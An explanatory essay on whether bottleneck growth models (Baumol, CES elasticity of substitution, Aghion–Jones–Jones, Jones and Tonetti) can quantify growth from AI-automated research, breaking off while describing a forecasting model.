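# Can bottleneck models put numbers on growth from AI-driven research?

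## Research, growth and Baumol's bottleneck argument

Economists trace most long-run growth in living standards to new technology, and new technology to research. Until recently, people did nearly all of that research. AI systems now do some of it, and if they come to do most of it, the world's research effort could grow very fast, because companies can copy AI systems but not scientists. Faster research would also produce better AI systems, which would speed up research further. Growth models that include this loop produce results ranging from a one-time improvement that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged to output that becomes infinite on a particular date.

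Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks whose scarcity limits total output however abundant everything else becomes. Some economists call them "weak links". If a new drug needs both chemistry and a clinical trial, and AI makes the chemistry instantaneous, patients still have to wait for the trial. If research in general works this way, automating nine tenths of it may achieve much less than that fraction suggests.

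### Baumol's two sectors

The argument began with William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which asked why large American cities kept running short of money even under honest and competent mayors. Baumol, an economist, sorted economic activities into two groups. In "progressive" activities, such as manufacturing, output per hour of work rises steadily. In the others it rises only occasionally. He thought that an activity's technology, rather than the accidents of its history, determines its group. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how much labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing that labour. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour each, and an audience would not welcome a performance with fewer players.

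Wages link the two groups. When factory workers produce more and earn more, schools and orchestras must also raise pay or lose their staff, even though their staff produce no more per hour. The cost of a lesson therefore rises without limit relative to the cost of an air conditioner.

An economy of 100 workers who make goods and lessons illustrates the effect on growth. At first, each worker can make one unit of either a year. Households want equal amounts of the two and will not substitute one for the other. Productivity in goods then grows by 7 per cent a year, doubling about every decade, while productivity in lessons stays the same.

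| Goods per worker | Workers making goods | Goods' share of spending | Output of each | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 9% | 91 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 99 | 0.07% |

Productivity in goods has risen a hundredfold, but output has not quite doubled. It never will, because even if goods required no labour, 100 workers could give only 100 lessons. As productivity in the fast sector rises, that sector's share of the economy shrinks, and overall growth falls towards the growth rate of the slow sector, which is zero here.

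This result depends on households insisting on lessons in proportion to goods, and Baumol also worked out the other case. If households instead keep spending half their money on each, 50 workers go on making goods, whose output grows at 7 per cent a year, and lessons stay at 50. Weighted by spending, the economy grows at 3.5 per cent a year indefinitely, while lessons become scarce relative to goods. Baumol thought that real economies contain both cases. Retailing and higher education kept their customers as their costs rose and so absorbed a growing share of the workforce, while stately homes and hand-worked furniture dwindled into luxuries. A stagnant sector therefore slows the economy only if people cannot or will not do without what it makes.

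### How easily one task stands in for another

Economists measure that stubbornness with the elasticity of substitution, σ: how easily one input or task can stand in for another. They usually bring it into a model through the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which combines the amounts of several tasks into one output. With two tasks, X₁ and X₂, that start at 1 and have equal weight, the function is

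Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight ½ is each task's cost share at the start, meaning its fraction of total spending. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so a very abundant task adds almost nothing to the sum, while a scarce task makes up nearly all of it because a very small number raised to a negative power is very large. The next table starts from an output of 1 and changes only the first task.

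| σ | First task ×10 | First task ×100 | First task without limit | First task falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 0.25 |

When σ is 0.5, each task is essential in two ways. Without it there is no output, and with a fixed amount of it, output can't rise above a ceiling, however much of the other task is done. The height of that ceiling depends on σ and the cost shares. When σ is exactly 1 (the "Cobb-Douglas" case, where Y is the geometric mean of the two tasks), output is still zero if either task is missing, but there is no ceiling. Above 1, neither limit applies, and an economy can rely on whichever task it has plenty of. Baumol's stubborn households are the extreme case of σ = 0.

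Much of the later argument is about σ because a seemingly small increase, from 0.5 to 1, changes the answer from "at most double" to "no limit".

### How research turns into technology

The other half of the story is about where productivity growth comes from. Growth economists write it as an idea production function, an equation that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries. Up to a constant it is

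dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here A is the level of technology and E is research effort, the combined input from people, AI systems and computing power. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ measures how discoveries increase with the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given research effort can produce by about 30 per cent.

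The ratio r = λ/β is called the "returns to research effort". It is roughly the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows r times as fast as effort. For example, if r is 0.5 and effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology eventually grows by 2 per cent a year. If effort stops growing and β is positive, technology growth gradually falls towards zero.

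There is good evidence that β is positive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Ideas about chips became much harder to find, but the returns to looking for them were still high. The 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density, at one doubling every two years, doubled about twenty times in the same decades. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, which puts r for chips somewhere near 5. This is rough arithmetic and assumes that both grew steadily. Whether r is anything like as high for AI software is a separate, disputed question.

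According to the OECD, critics of Bloom and colleagues dispute whether research productivity should be measured by proportional or absolute gains. If a fixed team adds the same number of bushels per acre to corn yields every year, its percentage gains shrink, but its ideas may not be getting harder to find. This dispute matters less for growth models than it seems, because the equation gives constant absolute gains from constant effort when β and λ are both 1. Both sides can accept that value of β and still disagree about whether it means ideas are getting harder to find.

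### Machines in the factory and in the laboratory

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) combine these two strands in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, output is a CES combination of many tasks, with σ below 1. Capital performs the automated tasks and people perform the rest. They chose σ below 1 partly to follow Baumol and partly because, with σ above 1, accumulating capital would be enough to make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without automation.

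In the production of goods, two effects oppose each other. When machines take over more tasks, their owners receive a larger share of the economy's income. But as machines multiply, what they make becomes cheap, and with σ below 1 people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines each year take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. The share of tasks done by machines climbs towards 100 per cent, yet the economy approaches a balanced growth path, where the main quantities each grow at a constant rate. Growth settles at about 2 per cent a year. Workers by then do very few of the tasks, but they still receive around two thirds of all income because those tasks are essential and expensive.

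That result is striking, but it shows little more than a possibility. It requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, so machines never improve once installed. Aghion and colleagues call this assumption too extreme, and when they also let machines improve, growth is generally no longer balanced. The result also fails if automation gets too far ahead of investment, because the workers' share of income then shrinks to zero. They add that economists do not know enough about how automation proceeds to pin down the model.

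They then apply the same task structure to the idea production function, so machines can do research tasks too. Suppose first that machines take over one more batch of these tasks and automation then stops. Research gets a one-time productivity gain, but the long-run growth rate does not change as long as β is positive, because human researchers are still the scarce input.

If automation continues, the outcome is better. Let θ be the fraction of the remaining human research tasks that machines take over each year, and n the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ equal to 1, the long-run growth rate of technology works out as

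growth rate = (θ/(1 − σ) + n)/β.

Without AI, the formula would contain only n. The extra term arises because automation concentrates researchers on fewer tasks. If people do half as many tasks, each task gets twice as many people, and half as many tasks are left to slow the rest. With σ at 0.5, the two effects multiply into a fourfold gain in effective research. For example, if the number of researchers stays constant, σ is 0.5 and β is 1, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 per cent, and automating 2 per cent gives 4 per cent. Growth is faster in the second case, but it stays steady in both and does not explode.

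Explosive growth requires stronger assumptions. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Full automation of goods production, combined with continuing technical progress, produces a Type I explosion. Full automation of research produces a Type II explosion if β is below 1, because capital then does the research, better technology yields more capital, and no human input is left to slow this feedback.

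With σ below 1, "full" has to be taken literally. At 99 per cent the last 1 per cent still governs growth. With σ equal to 1 partial automation can be enough. Write α for the automated share in goods, m for the automated share in research and κ for the exponent on technology in goods production. Growth then explodes if

κ/(1 − α) × m/β > 1.

With half of all tasks automated in both places and β at one half, any κ above one half meets the condition. So an explosion that is impossible when σ is slightly below 1 might require automating only half the tasks when σ equals 1.

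Aghion and colleagues also thought bottlenecks could remain after full automation. Ideas may run out whether people or machines are looking for them. An AI system might get round the limits of what one human mind can learn, but, in their fishing analogy, "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". Slow progress in physical technology could also hold back growth, as in Baumol's argument. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and thermodynamics limits their further gains. If even a superintelligence could perfect only some tasks, the others would determine how rich everyone gets. Aghion and colleagues point out that faster computers have not so far brought faster growth.

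### The software-only singularity

Most of the recent argument is about a narrower loop that leaves out factories and even chip plants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Davidson (2023) used the phrase "software-only singularity" for runaway growth in AI software on a fixed stock of computing power. The phrase, like "software intelligence explosion", has come to mean accelerating AI progress from software improvements alone, without additional chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes two kinds of software improvement. Developers can get the same performance from less computation, which lets them run more copies on the same chips, or they can build systems that do things earlier ones could not.

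Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures A as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields. The simplest version of the model assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, so research effort is E = cA. Putting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. Each doubling of software doubles research effort, which produces r further doublings of software. If r is 1.2, each round brings more doublings than the last, and if r is 0.7, the process slows down.

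Researchers define an explosion in different ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires only that the growth rate rise at a sustained proportional rate while outside inputs stay fixed, and mentions infinite technology in finite time as another reasonable definition. These definitions correspond to the economists' Type I and Type II explosions.

The simple version leaves out bottlenecks, such as waiting for a human to do a task that machines cannot do or for chips to run an experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that real AI research probably depends on large experiments as well as on thought, and this is where the two traditions start to disagree.

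### Ceiling, threshold, growth rate, date

People who argue about these models often compare answers to different questions. A growth model can give four kinds of answer, which require different amounts of information.

The easiest number to calculate is a ceiling, the largest gain possible when some tasks become infinitely productive and the rest do not change. In the example of goods and lessons, the ceiling was a factor of two. The calculation uses the cost shares and σ but no information about time, so it can't show whether reaching the ceiling would take a year or a century.

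A threshold such as r > 1 separates progress that speeds up from progress that peters out, and adding a bottleneck can change that threshold substantially. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models AI research as depending on both cognitive labour and computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a human team of constant size could set off an explosion without any AI, which nobody has observed. A threshold also gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't distinguish an r of 1.01 from an r of 3, though the two would lead to very different worlds.

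The modeller has to supply speeds to get a growth rate. In the formula of Aghion and colleagues, the speed is θ, the pace at which the remaining human tasks are automated. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* instead assumes an initial speed-up when AI systems take over AI research, then uses r to determine whether the pace rises or falls from there.

A date is the hardest prediction to get from these models. In the simplest case that Aghion and colleagues solve, where fully automated research effort grows in proportion to technology and λ is 1, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of (1 − β) and the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, the singularity is 100 years away with β at 0.5, 200 years away with β at 0.75, and 1,000 years away with β at 0.95. All three economies are on the explosive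 side of the threshold. These times are counted from the day research becomes fully automated, which the equation does not predict.

Baumol's argument by itself comes closest to giving a ceiling. But the claims people most want to test are about growth rates and dates, namely that AI-driven research will add a percentage point to growth or lead to runaway growth within a few years. Which of the four can bottleneck models provide, and under what assumptions?

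## From a bottleneck argument to a number

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate a ceiling from the CES function and one observable fact, the share of total spending that goes to the tasks in question. They label the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change, but anyone can check the derivation.

### The ceiling formula

Divide all the tasks in an economy into two groups. Machines are about to become infinitely productive at the first group, whose output is X₁. Nothing changes in the second group, whose output is X₂. Total output Y is a CES combination of the two:

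Y^ρ = w₁X₁^ρ + w₂X₂^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much each group matters, and no statistical office publishes them. Spending is easier to find. In a competitive market, where each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, a group's cost share equals its term's fraction of the sum. If s is the cost share of the first group, then

s = w₁X₁^ρ / Y^ρ and 1 − s = w₂X₂^ρ / Y^ρ.

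Now let X₁ grow without limit. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so the term w₁X₁^ρ shrinks to zero. Only the second term remains. Call the new output Y′ and divide by the old:

(Y′/Y)^ρ = w₂X₂^ρ / Y^ρ = 1 − s.

Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), this becomes

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The unobservable weights have dropped out. With s and σ both at 0.5, output can at most double, as in the earlier CES example. When s is small, the gain is approximately s × σ/(1 − σ), so at σ = 0.5 it is about equal to the cost share. In that case, if people spend 2 per cent of their money on something, an infinite supply of it makes them about 2 per cent richer.

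### Infinite software, infinite thought

Before modelling growth over time, Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to two examples. The first is software, which they put at about 2 per cent of GDP. If every task that software companies perform became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 0.9 per cent with σ at 0.3, by 2 per cent with σ at 0.5 and by 6 per cent with σ at 0.75. The 2 per cent share comes from the accounts of the publishing industry, which includes software companies, so it presumably excludes programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Doubling the share to include them would only roughly double these small gains.

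The second example is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third. They report that infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by 1.18 at σ = 0.3, although the formula gives 1.19. The gain is 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, and output more than triples at σ = 0.75.

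Jones and Tonetti's evidence for 0.3 starts with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed that literature and argued for an average elasticity of 0.3, while Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ, which describes only how well one task makes up for another. The estimates also include the effect of automation, since firms that replace labour with capital often do so by handing whole tasks to machines.

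They also look at computers' share of income in American private business, which peaked at around 4.3 per cent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even as computing power became vastly more abundant. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence for 0.3 in particular, since an upper limit of 0.7 is also consistent with 0.6.

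Both examples are also narrower than they sound. Infinite software here means an infinite amount of what software does today. It excludes software that learns to do the work of accountants or surgeons, which would raise s. Jones and Tonetti estimate that most of the historical benefit of automation came from giving machines more tasks, so a calculation that keeps the list of mach
 tasks fixed leaves out what has historically been the main source of benefit.

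### Automating half of research, or nearly all of it

The same algebra works for research if Y stands for research effort E and s is the share of research spending that goes to tasks AI will take over and perform infinitely well. Each figure below is the factor by which research effort rises. The figures are illustrative calculations from Jones and Tonetti's formula, not published estimates.

| Share of research spending automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
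|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Automating half of research could raise research effort by 35 per cent or multiply it by eight, depending only on the value of σ. The assumptions about AI can be the same in both cases. At 99 per cent automation, the same two values of σ multiply research effort by 7 and by a million.

The rows also show why the last few tasks matter so much. When σ is 0.5, going from nothing to 90 per cent automation multiplies effort by 10, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by 10 again. The two steps have the same effect because each removes nine tenths of the work that people still do, and the formula depends only on how much of that work is left. In proportional terms, a laboratory that has automated 90 per cent of its spending is halfway to 99 per cent.

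As long as β is positive, doubling research effort raises growth only temporarily. It eventually leaves technology higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^r. If r is 0.5, that is a gain of 41 per cent, so living standards do not double.

### Machines with a finite speed

Real machines are not infinitely productive. Suppose that output on the automated tasks rises by a factor m instead. The first term in the CES sum then shrinks without disappearing, and total output rises by the factor

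[(1 − s) + s·m^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

If AI performs half of research, measured by cost, ten times as fast, research effort rises by a factor of 1.34 when σ is 0.3, 1.8 when σ is 0.5 and 2.5 when σ is 0.75. The ceilings in those three cases are 1.35, 2 and 8. When tasks are strong complements, a tenfold speed-up therefore delivers almost all of the possible gain, and a laboratory would gain little by paying for a thousandfold speed-up. When σ is 0.75, the faster machine would be worth having, because a thousandfold speed-up raises research effort by a factor of 6.

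Speed also matters more when few human tasks remain. If AI performs 99 per cent of research ten times as fast as people and σ is 0.5, effort rises by a factor of 9.2, far below the ceiling of 100. It is therefore important in some versions of the model whether AI researchers will think ten or ten thousand times faster than people, but nearly irrelevant in others.

### Where the freed researchers go

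The calculations so far assume that when AI takes over half of research, the people who used to do that half stop contributing instead of helping with the other half. Jones and Tonetti state this condition as "Assuming no other changes", and it has a very large effect on the answer.

Suppose instead that all research tasks are identical, that people initially do all of them, and that researchers can switch freely. A share s of the researchers worked on the tasks that AI now performs. Once they move, each remaining task has 1/(1 − s) times as many people, and its output rises by that factor. Because the automated tasks no longer limit anything, total research effort rises by the same factor, on top of the original gain:

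(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.3, automating half of research now multiplies effort by 2.7 instead of 1.35. Automating 90 per cent gives 27 instead of 2.7, and automating 99 per cent gives 720 instead of 7.2. These figures are also illustrative. At σ = 0.5, automating half gives the fourfold gain from the model of Aghion and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti use the larger exponent in the historical part of their paper, where workers do move as machines take over tasks.

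The right version depends on the work and on how long people have to adjust. A chemist displaced by AI can't run a clinical trial next week, but she might be able to after a few years of retraining. If research is limited by time in a particle accelerator, moving more people into it helps very little. If λ is below 1, discoveries rise by less than effort does.

The same assumption affects the economy-wide example. Suppose that cognitive work becomes infinitely productive and that all cognitive workers, who earn half of all wages, move into physical jobs, where they are as productive as the people already there. Capital stays where it is. With σ at 0.3, GDP then rises by 48 per cent instead of 19. That is still a modest gain from infinitely productive cognitive work, but it is two and a half times the gain in the original exercise, with the same technology.

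### Benjamin Jones's research laboratory

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, wrote the 2017 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones (the Jones of Jones and Tonetti). His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the bottleneck argument directly to research. He imagines a team with a fixed budget that wants to make progress on an outcome such as a cancer drug, solar cell efficiency or the productivity of a whole economy. Progress requires many tasks, which he combines with a CES function with σ below 1.

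In his model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. The team gives a task to a machine when the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. Machines here include AI as well as microscopes, telescopes and centrifuges. The team takes wages and machine prices as given and divides its budget to make progress as fast as possible.

The model lets the research team reallocate money between tasks, so its ceiling has the exponent 1/(1 − σ). For a cost share of one third and σ at 0.5, Jones gets a factor of 2.25, while Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 1.5. The two versions are easy to mix up, even in Jones's own explanations. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) said that making half of all research tasks infinitely productive would only double progress. If all tasks are equal, so that half of them take half the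 spending, his paper's formula gives a factor of 4, because the team moves its budget to the remaining tasks.

The paper has no new dataset and relies mainly on two numbers from other sources. The first is labour's share of research spending, which American and OECD statistics put at about two thirds, leaving one third for everything else. The second is the strength of bottlenecks, which Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) estimated in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found complements everywhere and, in the median field, a value equivalent to σ = 0.5. That estimate comes from variation in the people on research teams. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines, which is plausible, but how well computation makes up for a missing experiment may differ from how well one colleague makes up for another.

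He supports the low value with an example from his own field. A computer takes about a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have sped up nearly as much. He admitted in his talk that it is hard to know how to measure this.

With those inputs, Jones works out what different advances in AI would do to the initial pace of progress.

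| Advance in AI (σ = 0.5) | Factor by which progress speeds up |
|---|---|
| Infinite productivity on half of current non-labour tasks | 1.44 |
| Infinite productivity on all current non-labour tasks | 2.25 |
| Machines take over every human task at today's average machine productivity | 2.25 |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinite productivity, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

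The 1.44 allows for much non-labour spending going on buildings, materials and laboratory equipment, which AI can't replace. For the case where machines take over every task at today's quality, Jones assumes that they already do half of all tasks for a third of the money. The factor is small because machines as good as today's are only moderately cheaper than people.

The figure of 225 needs the most scrutiny. In that case, machines account for all of the old non-labour spending and nine tenths of the labour spending, so only one fifteenth of the original costs remain as a bottleneck. Squaring 15 gives 225, but a laboratory that could not move any of its budget would get a factor of 15 from the same AI.

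Jones then asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, which is his definition of transformative AI. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase is impossible until AI takes over roughly half of current human research tasks, however well it performs them. If AI takes over 60 per cent of the tasks, machines also have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 per cent only about 10 times. He concludes that the range of tasks AI can perform matters more than how well it performs them.

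This conclusion follows fairly directly from the model, and it would hold even if σ were quite uncertain, as long as σ is well below 1. The particular thresholds are less reliable because they depend on a one-third cost share averaged over very different kinds of research. Jones expects the answer to differ by field. Superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but experiments would hold it back in drug development or particle physics.

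Baumol's argument also applies outside the laboratory, to the fields whose products make up the economy, so Jones thinks it would be harder to speed up the whole economy tenfold than to speed up one area tenfold. He does not find smaller gains disappointing. He calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would be about 50 times higher in 150 years.

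### What every forecast needs

All of these calculations use the same inputs. In the base case, AI automates half of research spending, σ is 0.5, the machines are infinitely productive and no researchers move. Research effort then doubles. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Change from the base case | Research effort rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Cost share of automated tasks | 50% becomes 90% | 10 |
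| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.5 becomes 0.75 | 8 |
| Machine speed | infinite becomes 10 times | 1.8 |
| Reallocation | none becomes complete | 4 |
| Path of automation | spread over 40 years instead of 10 | 2, but at 1.7% a year instead of 7% |

Research accounts list wages and equipment rather than tasks, so even cost shares, which look like the easiest of these to measure, can't be taken directly from them. Benjamin Jones suggests using AI benchmarks, which at least break research into pieces. One benchmark, PaperBench, splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In the 2025 results he cites, the best AI system could replicate 21 per cent of them. To turn such a score into a cost share, someone would still have to measure how much of researchers' time each task takes.

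Benchmarks can also help estimate machine speed, if researchers record what a correct answer costs from a machine and from a person. The usual headline score is less useful because it is a simple average, which treats tasks as perfect substitutes. An excellent result on one question makes up for a failure on another, whereas excellent work on one part of a rocket or a proof doesn't make up for a failure in another part. Jones proposes to estimate σ itself by experiment, varying the effort that goes into each task and observing how the final result changes.

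The path of automation is the only one of the five inputs that involves time. If σ is 0.5, researchers move freely and AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every decade, research effort quadruples every decade, or grows by about 15 per cent a year. If each halving takes 40 years, effort grows by 3.5 per cent a year. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so he expects the large gains to come late.

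## Weak-link models that predict slow acceleration

American income per person has risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, even as machines have taken over human tasks. Electric light, combustion engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period, and some of these inventions also automated parts of research. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones stresses that none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

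In a talk in May 2026, Jones also suggested a gloomier reading of the same history. Great inventions may have only kept growth from slowing, and AI could simply be the next one, keeping growth at 2 per cent for a while longer. Even useful inventions take time to spread. His example was self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

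History of this kind makes slow acceleration plausible, but forecasting its speed requires estimates of how fast machines took over tasks in the past and how much growth resulted. Jones and Tonetti attempt these estimates in the first half of their paper (version 0.4, 29 March 2026), then use them in a model of the future.

### People and machines on a fixed list of tasks

Production in their model needs every task on a fixed list. Output is a CES combination of the tasks with σ at 0.3, multiplied by a catch-all term Z for other influences on productivity, such as better products or badly allocated resources. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

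output of task i = kᵢ × machines used + hᵢ × people used.

Here kᵢ is how much of the task one machine can do and hᵢ is how much one person can do. As in Benjamin Jones's laboratory, each task goes to whichever is cheaper, the machine or the person. Robot welders can therefore replace human welders, but no number of robot welders can make up for a missing engine.

Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and treat work that did not exist in 1900, such as filling in spreadsheets, as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Adding new tasks would also make the model behave strangely, because each additional essential task could hold up production.

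In the model, automating a task adds nothing to growth at first, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving much more than the worker does. Jones and Tonetti compare this to Apple's contribution to growth, which is tiny in the company's first year but enormous over its lifetime.

Their main equation separates the two sources of growth:

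productivity growth = (g_Z + g_h) + s(g_k − g_h).

Productivity means total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital, labour and education. The three growth rates are those of the catch-all term, people and machines, and s is capital's share of costs. The first bracket is the growth that would happen if machines improved no faster than people. The second part is the extra growth from machines improving faster, which applies only to the share of costs that goes to machines.

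### Which tasks machines take first

No statistical office publishes g_k or g_h, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from what happens to workers when machines take over a task. Like the freed researchers earlier, these workers move into the remaining tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. Subtracting this effect from the growth of output per worker leaves the improvement in people and in everything else.

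The size of the effect depends on how much labour the newly automated tasks used. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks used, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people were still doing. That is, they assume firms tend to automate tasks where labour is expensive.

They defend this with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution improved human walking and vision over millions of years but did very little for chess or arithmetic, so people tend to be bad at tasks that are easy for machines. People spend many hours on the tasks they do badly, and machines have their greatest advantage on those same tasks.

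The assumption is reasonable for threshing grain, but it could fail elsewhere. Spell-checking, for example, was easy to automate and had never employed many people. If tasks like that were typical, automation would have released fewer workers than Jones and Tonetti assume, and their method would overestimate how fast machines improved. They present the assumption as one that later research could test.

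With it, they get an upper limit on the first bracket:

g_Z + g_h ≤ g_L − x/(1 − σ).

Here g_L is the growth of output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. The automation rate x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Every value except σ and x comes from government data.

### ChatGPT as economic historian

Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to estimate x from the historical literature but decided this would take too long. They instead used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes a report on them.

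Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research in two steps for each industry. It first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines were doing in each decade. They instructed it to use reputable empirical sources and to avoid macroeconomic models. They then took a simple average over the tasks.

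The estimated automated share of tasks in American private business as a whole was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 per cent, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. The rate was 4.2 per cent in computer manufacturing and 1.6 per cent in retail.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", which is fair. If a task list breaks factory work into many small steps and management into a few large ones, a simple average will overstate the automated share. The printed instructions for the car industry also include a question about what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the agricultural version. They intend to repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error, which would show how consistent the tool is, but checking its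 accuracy would require comparing its answers with a separate historical record.

### What past automation contributed

For private business since 1950, g_L was 2.3 per cent a year. The crowding effect was 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent, so people and everything else contributed about −0.1 per cent. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and nearly all of it must therefore have come from machines. Since machines' share of income was only 35 per cent, they had to improve 3.6 points a year faster than labour. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every sector that Jones and Tonetti studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

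People have improved little in these data, but government statisticians had already removed the effect of education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking on any new tasks. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work. Their output would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of 42 per cent. Faster improvement in machines raises productivity only in proportion to that share, so 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared. In a similar exercise starting in 1987, the loss is 57 per cent in the car industry and 50 per cent in both retail and software.

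This is an accounting exercise, because it assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with no prospect of using them for new tasks. It is still good evidence that using machines for more tasks mattered more than improving their performance on tasks they already did. The strength of that evidence depends on the two inputs that government data do not supply.

| Private business, since 1950 | Machines improved faster than labour by at least | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation, at least |
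|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points a year | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points a year | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 points a year | not reported |

A loss of 134 per cent means productivity would have fallen. At σ = 0.5, the method implies that people and everything else got worse by 0.9 per cent a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

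The last row is the most worrying, because if machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the guaranteed gap between machines and labour would almost vanish. By the same formula, the guaranteed loss from freezing automation would be at most 3 or 4 per cent. These are lower limits, so automation may still have been important, but they show that the headline results depend largely on one language model's historical estimates.

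### Turning the past into a forecast

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add the idea production function. Technology is a stock of ideas, Q, and research effort is the output spent on research, a fixed share of the total. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, so the returns to research effort, r, are one third, a value they take from Bloom and colleagues.

Ideas improve people slowly and machines quickly. Every person's productivity is Q^θₕ, while a machine's productivity at task i is Q^θₖ × f(i). The tasks run from 0, the easiest for machines, to 1, the hardest, and f falls along the way:

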